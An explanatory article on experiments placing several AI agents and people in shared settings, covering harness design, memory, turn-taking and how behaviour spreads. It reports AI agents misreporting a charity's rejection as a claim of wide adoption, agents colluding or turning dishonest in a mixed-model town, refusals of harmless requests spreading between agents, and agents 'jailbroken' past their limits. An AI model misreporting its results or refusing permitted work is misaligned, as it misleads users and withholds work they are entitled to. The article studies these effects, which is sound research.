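# Experiments in which several AI agents and several humans share a social setting

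## What these experiments are and where they came from

Since 2024, researchers and independent groups have put several AI systems into a shared setting, usually with several people, and recorded what happened over days or months. The setting may be a chat server, a simulated town, a marketplace or a social network. One early example, Act I, ran in 2024 on the chat service Discord, with at least ten AI participants and, on a typical day, three or four people. Its organiser, who goes by the name ampdot, listed some typical moments on the project's page at Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects. In one, Meta's Llama 405B Instruct debated a model writing in the character of Anthropic's Claude Opus, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to moderate.

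In most tests of language models, a person or a script asks one model a fixed list of questions, one at a time, and reads each answer. The model has no one else to talk to and can't start or leave a conversation. In Act I, humans and models could all write at the same time, choose whom to answer, and start or leave conversations. This let a researcher see how Sonnet behaved towards two quarrelling models, which would be hard to test with a fixed list of questions.

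### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which produces a base model. A base model will continue a novel, a quarrel or a chat log in whatever character the text suggests. Further training turns it into an assistant model, which answers requests in a fairly steady, helpful voice and refuses some of them. Act I included both kinds of model in the same setting, so a base model could play the part of Claude Opus in a debate.

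An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can take actions as well as reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads, controls when the model runs, and carries out the tool calls the model writes. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may give the agent a name, a role and rules. Two agents can therefore share one model and still come across as different characters. Keltham and January, two characters in Act I, both ran on Claude 3 Opus.

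The context window is the text that a model can read at one time. The model has no access to anything outside it unless the harness fetches it. An experiment that lasts for weeks soon produces more text than any window can hold, so most agents also have persistent memory, kept in files or a database that they write to and later reread. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without such memory, which rereads the same project notes every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. Missing memory also affected social interactions in Act I, where the software carried no history from one channel to another. An agent that had argued with somebody in one channel had no record of the argument in the next.

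A shared channel is a chat room where several agents and several people read and write messages. A run is one complete execution of an experiment from its starting conditions. Chance affects every reply a model produces, so runs with the same starting conditions can turn out differently. For this reason, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, started an identical world of 50 agents ten times. They regard most published findings in the field as anecdotes, since most come from a single run.

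### What counts as a relationship, and what counts as emergent

Both words invite overreading, and both need a test that someone can apply to a log file.

In this field, a "relationship" is a lasting pattern of interaction specific to one partner, and the word doesn't imply feelings. Alisch and colleagues count a pair as having a lasting tie once the two have been in contact in seven consecutive hourly windows. They based this threshold on their data, in which pairs were more likely to keep talking the longer they had already talked, with the probability levelling off near 0.9 at about seven hours. The software's stored records about a pair are weaker evidence of a relationship than the pair's interactions. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulated towns, the memory system labels every other agent by attributes such as alliance, conflict and level of trust. Reading back the label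 "alliance" gives an agent a reason to behave like an ally, so the evidence for a bond has to come from what the two agents go on to do.

Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that the experiment's prompts and rules don't call for. To check a claim of emergence, a researcher first reads the prompts and rules, then traces the pattern through the messages. Many claims fail at the first step. *Emergence World*, for example, assigns roles that include "conflict mediator", so the agent with that role is following instructions when it mediates.

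Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew attention early in 2026 when thousands of bots appeared to be discussing philosophy, consciousness and religion. *Week In Review, Briefly #20*, a Faster, Please! newsletter, gives a more mundane explanation: developers train these models on Reddit posts and science fiction, so the models produce similar text on a social network. If that is right, the discussions could fit the definition of emergent, because no prompt requested them, yet owe little to the agents' interaction. According to the newsletter, humans also probably steered many of the posts. If so, those posts don't meet even this loose definition.

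### The simulated village of 2023

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of this work, although its simulated village had no people in it during the main test. The village, Smallville, was built in the style of the game The Sims and held 25 agents running on GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description in plain English. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to talk about local politics with a colleague. The harness split the description into phrases, which became the agent's first memories. Park and colleagues caution that when they write that an agent "goes" somewhere or "does" something, they mean it as one would of a Disney character and are not suggesting genuine agency.

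Two days of village life would not fit into the model's context window. The solution was to store everything and fetch little. Whatever an agent perceived, including its own actions, went into a dated list called the memory stream; Park and colleagues call these entries observations. Before the agent acted, the harness scored every entry and passed the model the highest-scoring ones that fitted:

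score = recency + importance + relevance

The harness rescaled each of the three terms to run from 0 to 1. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last used. The language model rated each memory's importance out of 10 when the memory formed, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts.

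The model made poor judgements when it had only observations to work from. Asked whom the student Klaus Mueller would choose to spend an hour with, it picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour Klaus ran into most often but barely knew. The remedy was a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the harness gave the model the 100 latest memory entries and asked which three questions it could best answer from them. The harness then fetched memories relevant to those questions and asked the model for general conclusions, each citing the entries that supported it. The harness stored these conclusions in the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them. With reflections available, the model picked Maria, who shared Klaus's interest in research.

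Each agent also planned its day, because a model that chooses actions based only on the present moment will send Klaus to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The agent drafted its day in five to eight broad pieces, and the harness had the model break these down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, the model also decided whether the agent should depart from the plan because of something it had just seen.

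To test whether each component made the agents more believable, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by believability. The complete agents scored 29.89 on a rating similar to the one used in chess. Without reflection the score fell to 26.88, and without reflection or planning it fell to 25.64. Human crowdworkers writing in the agents' voices scored 22.95, and agents with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. The test covered only single agents answering questions, and any memories the reduced versions used had been formed by complete agents, so the comparison doesn't show how a village of reduced agents would have fared.

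People remember the group result, which comes from one run of two game days. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited the agents she met. Maria helped decorate the cafe and asked Klaus to come with her. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and 8 knew that another agent, Sam Moore, was running for mayor, which only Sam had known at the start. Park and colleagues checked this by asking every agent and then finding the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news, so a made-up "yes" would not count. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to attend.

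The route that news of the party took was emergent, and so was Maria's invitation to Klaus. The party itself was not, since a prompt asked for it, and neither was the crush behind the invitation. The evidence on relationships is thinner. Park and colleagues counted a tie when two agents each knew of the other, which is a much lower bar than seven hours of continued contact. By that measure, the share of connected pairs rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs.

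Word of the party may also have spread so well because the agents were too agreeable and rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspect this was an effect of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Other agents pressed ideas for the party on Isabella, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely refused, and by the end she said she was keenly interested in English literature.

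### From the closed village to live settings

Smallville was a closed simulation. When an agent made an espresso, the harness prompted the language model for the coffee machine's new state and treated the output as what had happened. Simulating two game days took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

From 2024 on, groups began to place agents in settings where the consequences of their actions came from other people and working tools. The AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, gives each agent a computer with an internet connection. Its co-founder Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, mentions a park cleanup and a contest to sell merchandise among the agents' past goals. The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day when the outside observer Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You’re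 Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. According to the AI Village blog, viewers helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them.

Other projects did not assign the agents a goal. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with no task beyond keeping themselves going on a limited budget. Scheduled wake-ups, called heartbeats, let them act without waiting for a message. The researchers opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built things the agents asked for, but did not intervene in their daily behaviour.

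More recent numbers are much larger. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories worked on alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, and produced 936 studies and almost 9,500 messages in 229 chats, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People chose the broad directions, supplied the computing power and set the budgets, while the agents came up with the hypotheses and designed the experiments.

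Work on simulated towns has continued alongside these experiments. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which the company Emergence AI set up in May 2026 and ran for two weeks. An advantage of a closed world is that researchers can return it to an earlier state and run it again, as Alisch and colleagues did. They can't do this with a live Discord server, because its members remember what has already happened.

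| Kind of setting | Number of agents | Part humans play | Duration | What can be learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation (Act I) | At least 10 | Three or four a day, as fellow participants | Open-ended, several hours a day | How a style or a refusal passes between participants |
| Long-running self-directed agents (OpenLife) | 6, plus one that implements code changes | Open accounts, make repairs, set no daily tasks | About 12 weeks by mid-June 2026, still running | Whether agents grow apart in character and form lasting ties |
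| Assigned goals in the real world (AI Village, alphaXiv) | 4 rising to 27; nearly 1,000 | Set goals or directions, pay the costs, sometimes intervene | Over a year; 12 weeks | Where group work succeeds or drifts from its purpose |
| Simulated towns (Smallville, Emergence World) | 25; five towns of 10 | Write the rules and characters, then mostly stay out | Two game days; two weeks | How rules, roles and the mix of models affect a group |
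| Personal agents in a community | Grows with the number of owners | Each owner has an agent to act for them | Depends on the community | Whether an agent serves its owner when it deals with other people and their agents |
| Social networks for agents (Moltbook) | Thousands | Probably steer many of the posts | Open-ended | What changes with scale, and how hard it is to tell an agent's post from a human's |

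### Why people run them

The practical reason for these experiments is that agents with different owners are going to meet in ordinary use, whether or not anyone has studied it. A company may buy one agent from a supplier that tests thoroughly and another from one that does not. Prasenjit Dey of Emergence AI, speaking to Shaastra, asked how anyone could be sure that the first agent would not notice the second's weakness and collude with it. Testing each agent alone with one user would not answer his question. In his colleague Deepak Akkil's towns, agents running on Claude stayed honest in a town of their own but behaved differently in a town that mixed four companies' models. This is only weak evidence, because there was a single mixed town.

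Errors also spread differently in a group. If a model invents a detail in a private chat, it misleads one user, who may well notice. Kozobarich describes how, in a group of agents, another agent can copy the detail into a document that others then use to make decisions. Each later step can be reasonable given what the agent has read.

The main doubt is whether any of these findings will hold for later models. Writing about Act I on Manifund, ampdot conceded that behaviours found in models of the GPT-4 generation might not appear in the next one, or that developers might notice them and train them out. The models in that Discord server are already old. Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of the failures she saw, particularly in memory and tool use, but doubts that they will fix those that arise between agents, such as a group's tendency to treat its own agreement as proof.

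## How a shared setting is built, from turn-taking to memory

People and agents in a shared channel usually aren't reading the same conversation. A person can scroll up to earlier messages, but an agent gets only the text that its harness assembles, and two agents in the same channel can get quite different texts. Following one message through the software shows where these differences arise.

### The path of one message

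Suppose three agents belong to a Discord channel where somebody asks why a website is down. The agents might run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat services, tools, memory and a scheduler. Several experiments from 2026 use it, including OpenLife and *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents.

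Each agent's harness handles the question separately. According to *Groups*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the harness first checks whether the owner has approved the channel, and drops the message if not. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent. If not, it keeps the message as background for later and doesn't run the model. So if the question mentions only one of the three agents, only that agent's model runs, and the other two agents stay silent without their models having decided to.

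On Discord, a reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, just as an @ sign and its name does. The agent's name in plain text also counts unless the owner has set other patterns, so two people talking about an agent can wake it by accident.

When the model does run, the harness gives it instructions, memory and a stretch of recent log. Binksmith explains that in the AI Village, the prompt starts with a description of the situation and the available tools, followed by the agent's own notes, recent chat messages and the agent's latest actions and thoughts. OpenClaw also inserts group messages that the agent skipped earlier. Its default settings restrict who can trigger an agent but not whose messages the model reads, so a stranger's messages can end up in the prompt even if the agent would never answer them.

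The model then writes either a reply or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again. OpenClaw normally posts a reply straight to the channel. It can also be set to require the agent to call a message tool to speak, in which case anything else the agent writes stays private. If the model answers without calling the tool, it can look to everyone else as if it ignored the question. Finally, the agent may write something to a memory file. Otherwise, it can recover the exchange later only if the harness lets it search old logs.

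### Who speaks next

Fixed rotation is the easiest turn-taking rule to program. The harness runs each agent in order, then starts again from the top of the list. Agents can't all reply at once, and each speaks equally often. But an agent with nothing to add must still write something unless the designer lets it pass, and the designer also has to decide when the conversation stops. Rotation suits an experiment that compares models under equal conditions. It can't show which agents would talk most, because the harness sets how often each one speaks.

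By default, an OpenClaw agent replies only when mentioned, so a conversation among agents ends as soon as one message names nobody. The same rule can also produce an endless loop. If the settings let agents trigger each other, a reply from agent A to agent B counts as a mention of B, and B's answer counts as a mention of A. The exchange then continues until one of the models declines to answer by writing a fixed code that the harness never posts. Masumori and colleagues report that messages between the OpenLife agents kept the group active when one agent's own activity declined, but could also lead to self-reinforcing loops.

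A third approach lets the model decide whether to reply. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* describes a product in public beta that answers any channel message it judges to warrant a reply. An OpenClaw owner can get similar behavior by turning off the mention requirement, so that every message runs the model. For that setup, OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* recommends a quiet mode, in which the agent can read the conversation and update its memory but posts to the channel only by calling the message tool.

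How much an agent talks under this rule depends on the model's training and the wording of its instructions. An earlier version of OpenClaw's default instructions included a warning against the "triple-tap", meaning several responses to one message. Agents in the AI Village sometimes had the opposite problem. Kozobarich saw one agent announce that it was wrapping up for the day and others follow, and the organisers eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents.

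When agents can all reply freely and at the same time, as in Act I, several start writing before any of them has read the others' replies, so a simple question can get the same answer three times. The number of replies can also grow quickly. If ten agents each answered every message they hadn't written themselves, one question from a person would bring 10 replies, those would bring 90, and those would bring 810. Real settings never get that far, because models sometimes stay quiet and replies cost money. Act I's organiser, ampdot, wrote on Manifund that model providers were refusing some requests because they exceeded rate limits, and that warning emojis in the project's screenshots marked failures. Without such markers, participants can't tell a failed request from an agent that had nothing to say.

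### Waking up without a message

All four rules determine who answers once a conversation has started. When the channel is quiet, an agent depends on heartbeats, which wake it at a regular interval. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or 48 wake-ups a day, and one hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. At each heartbeat, the harness sends the model a standard prompt, plus a short checklist if the owner or the agent has written one. The agent can then do something on the list, alert its owner, or answer with the silent code. The harness skips the heartbeat if the agent is busy, or if the checklist exists but is empty.

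By default, these alerts go only to the owner's private chat. A researcher who wants agents to start conversations in a shared channel therefore usually has to change that setting first, so some of the initiative that observers later credit to the agents comes from the researcher's change.

OpenClaw also runs scheduled tasks, known as cron jobs, such as a briefing at seven every morning. A job can run in its own session and post its result to a particular channel.

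These mechanisms don't make an agent self-directed. An agent could put a list of steps in its heartbeat checklist and work through them for days, but Shapira and colleagues found that theirs rarely did. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions, even Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February 2026, and before then most seemingly autonomous actions involved a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email.

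An agent that is woken repeatedly can also get stuck in a loop if an instruction is vague. One agent in the same study was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same emails because the instruction had no stopping condition. The researchers took several days to correct the instruction. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

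In OpenLife, the agents' spontaneous messages rose steeply after the researchers changed the prompt in late April 2026. The researchers removed a clause against having independent goals and the default habit of staying silent when idle. They also changed the labels in the transcripts the agents read, from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the run and concede that they can't separate the effects. They count a message as spontaneous if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes, a generous definition that an agent meets automatically when it posts after a heartbeat in a quiet room.

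### The files an agent can rewrite

Most of what an OpenClaw agent keeps between sessions is in a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the current layout.

| File | Contents | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, general manner and emoji | Every session |
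| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner |
| Daily notes, one file per date | A running record of events | The latest two days at the start of a new session; older notes through search |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | Steps for choosing a name and personality | Once, after which the agent deletes it |

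In the February study the heartbeat checklist was another such file, HEARTBEAT.md. Newer versions keep it in a database.

The agents in that study could edit all of these files, including their own operating instructions. If an agent turns sarcastic in its third week, it may have written a line about sarcasm into SOUL.md the week before. A researcher can check this if somebody has kept dated versions of the folder. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from the university laboratory that hosted the study, describes a new agent as generic and a week-old one as having accounts, opinions and a running feud with its sibling. These are enthusiastic owners' impressions, not measurements, but the mechanism is clear, because each session starts from files that earlier sessions changed. People don't always write the first version of these files. One agent, Flux, got its initial set-up through a conversation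 with Ash.

### What rereading costs

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it the conversation again each time. Suppose a channel receives n messages of t tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and an agent rereads the whole log whenever a new message arrives. It reads t tokens at the first message, 2t at the second, and so on:

t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2 ≈ t × n²/2

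With 1,000 messages of 60 tokens, the agent reads about 30 million tokens, nearly all of them from rereading the log. The finished log is only 60,000 tokens long and would fit in the context window of many current models. Ten agents would together read about 300 million tokens, and doubling the length of the log would quadruple the number of tokens read.

Two of the settings already described reduce the total. If the agent wakes only when it is mentioned, and one message in ten mentions it, it reads about 3 million tokens. If it wakes for every message but reads only the latest 50, a limit that appears in one of OpenClaw's sample configurations, the total is also about 3 million. Once that limit is reached, the total grows in proportion to the number of messages instead of its square.

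The same arithmetic applies to heartbeats. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses around 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens with the full history or at most 240,000 with fresh sessions, even if the agent does nothing else. One of the OpenLife agents began with a heartbeat every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. More than half of ampdot's monthly budget went to tokens during Act I. The AI Village, with a little over 15 agents running four hours a day, cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure.

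### How each kind of memory changes the past

Because full histories cost so much, every long-running experiment has to leave something out, and the choice affects what its agents get wrong.

The simplest method is to cut the oldest messages from the raw log. The remaining messages are exact, but important old messages are lost before trivial recent ones. For example, an agent that sees only the last 50 messages can't see a promise made 60 messages ago.

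The AI Village relies mainly on summaries that the agents write for themselves every 40 actions and shorten when they grow too long. Kozobarich found that rewriting these summaries tends to preserve conclusions but remove the doubts attached to them. "I think the form works, but I only tried it once" becomes "the form works" after a rewrite or two. Agents can also drop facts altogether, and Binksmith mentions some that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

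If there are several channels, the designer must also choose whether to keep their histories separate or merge them. OpenClaw keeps a separate session for each group by default, which leaves the same gaps between channels as in Act I. OpenLife merged the sessions into one record for each agent. Merging gives the agent a continuous history, but it makes prompts longer and creates a risk that the agent will repeat something private in front of the wrong people.

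Searchable notes, like Smallville's memory stream, stay out of the prompt until a search by meaning or exact words retrieves them. This works only if somebody wrote the information down and the agent searches for it. Kozobarich observed that the Village agents left thorough guides and lists of lessons, seldom went back to them, and learned the same lessons again. Automatic searches can also fail. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, one automatic search, for project notes, has one second to finish. If the storage is slow, the model answers without those notes, possibly several times in a row.

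OpenLife stores facts in a graph, where a language model judges which ones belong together. Masumori and colleagues compared this with three other methods, using twelve questions about one agent's memory. Another language model graded the relevance of each answer from 0 to 3 without being told which method produced it. Searching for single facts by similarity scored 1.83, searching for whole files scored 2.00, giving the model an index of the entire memory scored 2.36, and the graph scored 2.53. With only twelve questions and scores that varied by about 0.8 points, the difference between the graph and the index could easily be chance. The difference in tokens is much clearer, with the graph using 721 per question and the index 20,226. However, the index gave the most complete answers, so the graph uses fewer tokens partly because it leaves things out. The graph also depends on a model's judgement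 for both the facts and the links between them.

With any of these designs, agents can come to treat an error as fact. During a session, an agent that doubts something can check its record of what it did, but later it may have only the note it saved to memory. Kozobarich traced one case through a Village project on global poverty, where the agents built a tool for checking benefits eligibility and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and saved it to memory to include in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. An agent that read the note later had no reason to doubt it, because the note was in its own memory and the rejection wasn't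 in front of it.

OpenClaw has some protection against bad notes. It tracks where a memory came from, and a background process called "dreaming" moves useful material from the daily notes to MEMORY.md, leaving out anything from untrusted sources. OpenClaw also advises agents to record who approved an action and when the approval expires, because a note saying only that something "is approved" could lead the agent to do it again months later. These measures deal with a note's origin and conditions, so they won't catch an agent's misreading of a trustworthy email.

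### Settings that pass for character

MEMORY.md is the clearest case of forgetting by design. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of operating instructions, forbids loading that file in group chats, to protect the owner's privacy. An agent that plans a trip with its owner in the morning can therefore seem unaware of it in a shared channel that afternoon. The file can also exceed the harness's size limit. OpenClaw then keeps the full version on disk and gives the model a shortened copy, so an observer who opens the file can find a fact that the agent just failed to recall.

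OpenClaw is a personal assistant, so these defaults make sense for it. Its security guidance warns against using an agent with many people at once, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from it. When an experiment puts such agents in a busy channel, they follow rules written for a different situation.

The source of an agent's reserve is harder to identify. In its introduction on the Bau Lab page, an agent named Quinn claims to "prefer watching to speaking". This may come from the default instructions, which list several reasons to stay silent, such as when someone has already answered or when a reply would interrupt. But other agents in the group worked from the same kind of file and didn't describe themselves this way, so the model, Quinn's later edits or its owner's choices may matter more. According to the page, some agents' collaborators wrote the introductions for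 them.

Differences in equipment can also look like differences in temperament. The AI Village gives its agents nearly the same software, but Binksmith lists some exceptions. Gemini agents get extra reminders, including one never to make more than one tool call in a response, which could make them seem more cautious than the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works only through text commands and sometimes asks other agents to help with tasks on the screen. Someone who saw only the chat might think it was the most cooperative member of the group, or the most dependent. The organisers also usually put the strongest model from each leading developer in one room and the remaining agents in another, so a map of who talks to whom would show two cliques created by the organisers.

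## How behaviour spreads in a shared conversation

A model's next message depends on the text it has just read, so one agent's habits can appear in another agent's replies. The best-known reports of this come from Act I, which published very few measurements. More recent experiments have measured the effect, mostly in much simpler settings without people.

### What participants reported from Act I

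Act I grew out of an attempt to build a "pro-social" AI character. Its organiser, ampdot, wrote on Manifund that the character seemed better off with other AIs as friends than in a sterile environment. The Discord server was invite-only, and two moderators had to approve each newcomer. It belonged to an existing community of roughly 20 to 30 people who study language models largely by talking to them. Its most active member was janus, the pseudonymous author of the essay *Simulators*.

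In Act I, people and AIs counted as equal members. According to ampdot, the AIs never talked to each other in unattended loops, so people could influence the conversations that Act I became known for.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Hermes 3 405B, all from 2024. Most of the other characters ran on the base version of Llama 405B, including one modelled on the French scientist François Arago. A few, such as Ruri, Aoi and Tsuika, came from other people's projects.

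ampdot made three main claims about what happened:

- **Refusals spread.** When Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests, other agents began refusing too. But some "jailbroken" agents, which people had already talked past their trained limits, became less prone to refuse after reading Sonnet's refusals and commenting on them.
- **Personalities spread.** Base models took up Sonnet's refusals, and Gemini took up habits of the base models.
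- **Agents on one model identified as one.** This happened especially with Claude 3 Opus. Its characters had different names and prompts, and nobody had told them they shared a model, yet they wrote as if they were a single being with one consciousness and one set of intentions.

In other episodes, one agent helped another. Llama 405B Instruct sometimes lapsed into strings of apparent junk. Once it recovered by itself, and another time the Arago character called on Opus to bring it back to coherence. The people picked up habits too. janus and ampdot settled a personal dispute with an "out of context" tag, which people had developed for steering Claude.

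The evidence for these effects is a selection of logs and social media posts. ampdot expected Act I to produce 15 to 45 gigabytes of logs a day and wanted to archive them for analysis, but the proposal includes no counts of events such as Gemini's refusals before and after Sonnet joined a channel. Without them, nobody can tell whether Sonnet's refusals more often led other agents to refuse or to resist refusing. One sympathetic commenter, Ivan Vendrov, found the research hard to follow and asked for fuller write-ups.

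The claim about shared identity is also weakened because Act I took place in channels where its members discussed language models. An agent could have read there which model another agent ran on, even if that information wasn't in its prompt.

### Why a model copies what it reads

Suppose somebody asks a channel for a rude limerick and Sonnet apologises and declines. The harness adds this reply to the log. When a base model's turn comes, it has to continue that log, so it is now more likely to apologise too. If it does, the next agent reads two apologies. This can happen even if no agent intends to imitate another.

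An agent's instructions only partly protect it from picking up other participants' behaviour, because the model receives both the instructions and the conversation as text. One line of a system prompt may describe a character as sarcastic, and fifty polite messages may follow it. Developers train assistant models to give the system prompt extra weight, but nothing strictly separates instructions from examples, and enough examples can outweigh an instruction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which copies of Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from their assigned personalities within eight rounds of talking to each other.

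The same mechanism can produce the opposite of copying. If people in the channel make fun of Sonnet's apology, the log then contains a refusal followed by mockery, and a model may continue with more mockery. This could explain the jailbroken agents' behaviour. It may also explain how Opus rescued Llama, since a few sensible messages would have given Llama something other than junk to continue.

A long conversation can also change how often a model refuses requests, even with no other model to copy. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let two copies of a model talk freely, then placed the finished conversation before new questions. Grok 4.3 then refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no increase. So if Act I's logs showed refusals rising after Sonnet arrived, we would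 still need to compare them with equally long conversations without Sonnet to tell whether Sonnet caused the rise.

### How strongly two models pull on each other

Ko and Geiping also tested directly whether models take on each other's style. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for a statement and the other against it. Each model debated a copy of itself and, in separate runs, other models. An embedding program converted each message into 384 numbers, so that similar messages lay close together. The researchers then compared the final messages:

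contraction = 1 − (distance when A and B debate each other ÷ distance when each debates its own copy)

A contraction of zero means debating brought the models no closer together, and 100% means their final messages coincided. Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs, so the models became more alike but remained easy to tell apart. It was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart.

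Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way from its own usual endpoint to its partner's, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. All the models also changed in ways unrelated to the partner's usual style, and these changes were larger than the movement towards the partner. Some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, but a simple blending of two personalities can't explain the results.

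Another language model scored the messages for particular traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did this more when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. Flattery spread in the same way from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite. This is good evidence for Act I's claim that agents take on each other's habits, at least when two models debate assigned sides. It doesn't show that they take on each other's opinions. Grok's messages came to resemble its partners', but its stated position hardly moved.

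*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers a longer period. It analysed seven million posts written over about a year by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents with memory. Agents tended to follow others that already posted similar things, so the study tracked how similarity changed with the length of a connection. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year, including among 4,805 agents that had started without any character description. However, connections were not assigned at random, and agents could search the same trending posts, so part of the growth may come from shared reading.

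### The naming game

It's hard to say exactly what has spread in a chat. The naming game avoids this problem by reducing behaviour to the choice of a letter. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all on the same model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024 preprint, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists both players' choices and the payoffs from its last five rounds. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group, so the agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

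All four models tested reached general agreement. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, where the length of a round scales with group size, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues published the choice probabilities for Llama 3.1 in a version with only two letters, Q and M, so a reader can work through a few rounds by hand. An agent with no memory picks M 50.8% of the time, so two new agents match about half the time. Suppose in round 1 agent A plays Q and its partner B plays M, while C and D both play M. In round 2, A meets C and B meets D, and each agent makes its most likely choice.

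| Agent | Round 1: played, saw | Chance of M in round 2 | Round 2: played, saw | Chance of M in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q, M | 95.1% | M, M | 100.0% |
| B | M, Q | 0.5% | Q, M | 84.8% |
| C | M, M | 99.0% | M, M | 99.9% |
| D | M, M | 99.0% | M, Q | 15.9% |

After their mismatch in round 1, A and B each switch to the letter they saw, so they swap letters. A then matches C on M and keeps it. B fails again, against D, and will probably return to M. D succeeded with M earlier but has just failed to match a Q, and will probably switch. If A meets B in round 3, they match on M with a probability of 84.8%, while C and D match only 16% of the time. Agreement therefore spreads through repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure.

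The same figures show how a group can develop a preference that its members lack at the start. B played M, then Q, failed both times, and has an 84.8% chance of returning to M. An agent that failed with Q, then M, has only a 45.1% chance of returning to Q. The chance of playing M in the third round, averaged over the eight most likely histories, is 56.3%. As more agents play M, more of them remember succeeding with it, and the small preference for M grows. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and testing one agent with an empty memory wouldn't reveal it.

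### How a few agents overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one. Enough of these agents converted everyone else. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, and ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. The two extremes come from different tests. The 2% figure comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48 with a three-round memory, where it amounts to a single agent. The 67% figure comes from Llama 2 in groups of 24 with a five-round memory, where it amounts to 16 agents, a majority of the group.

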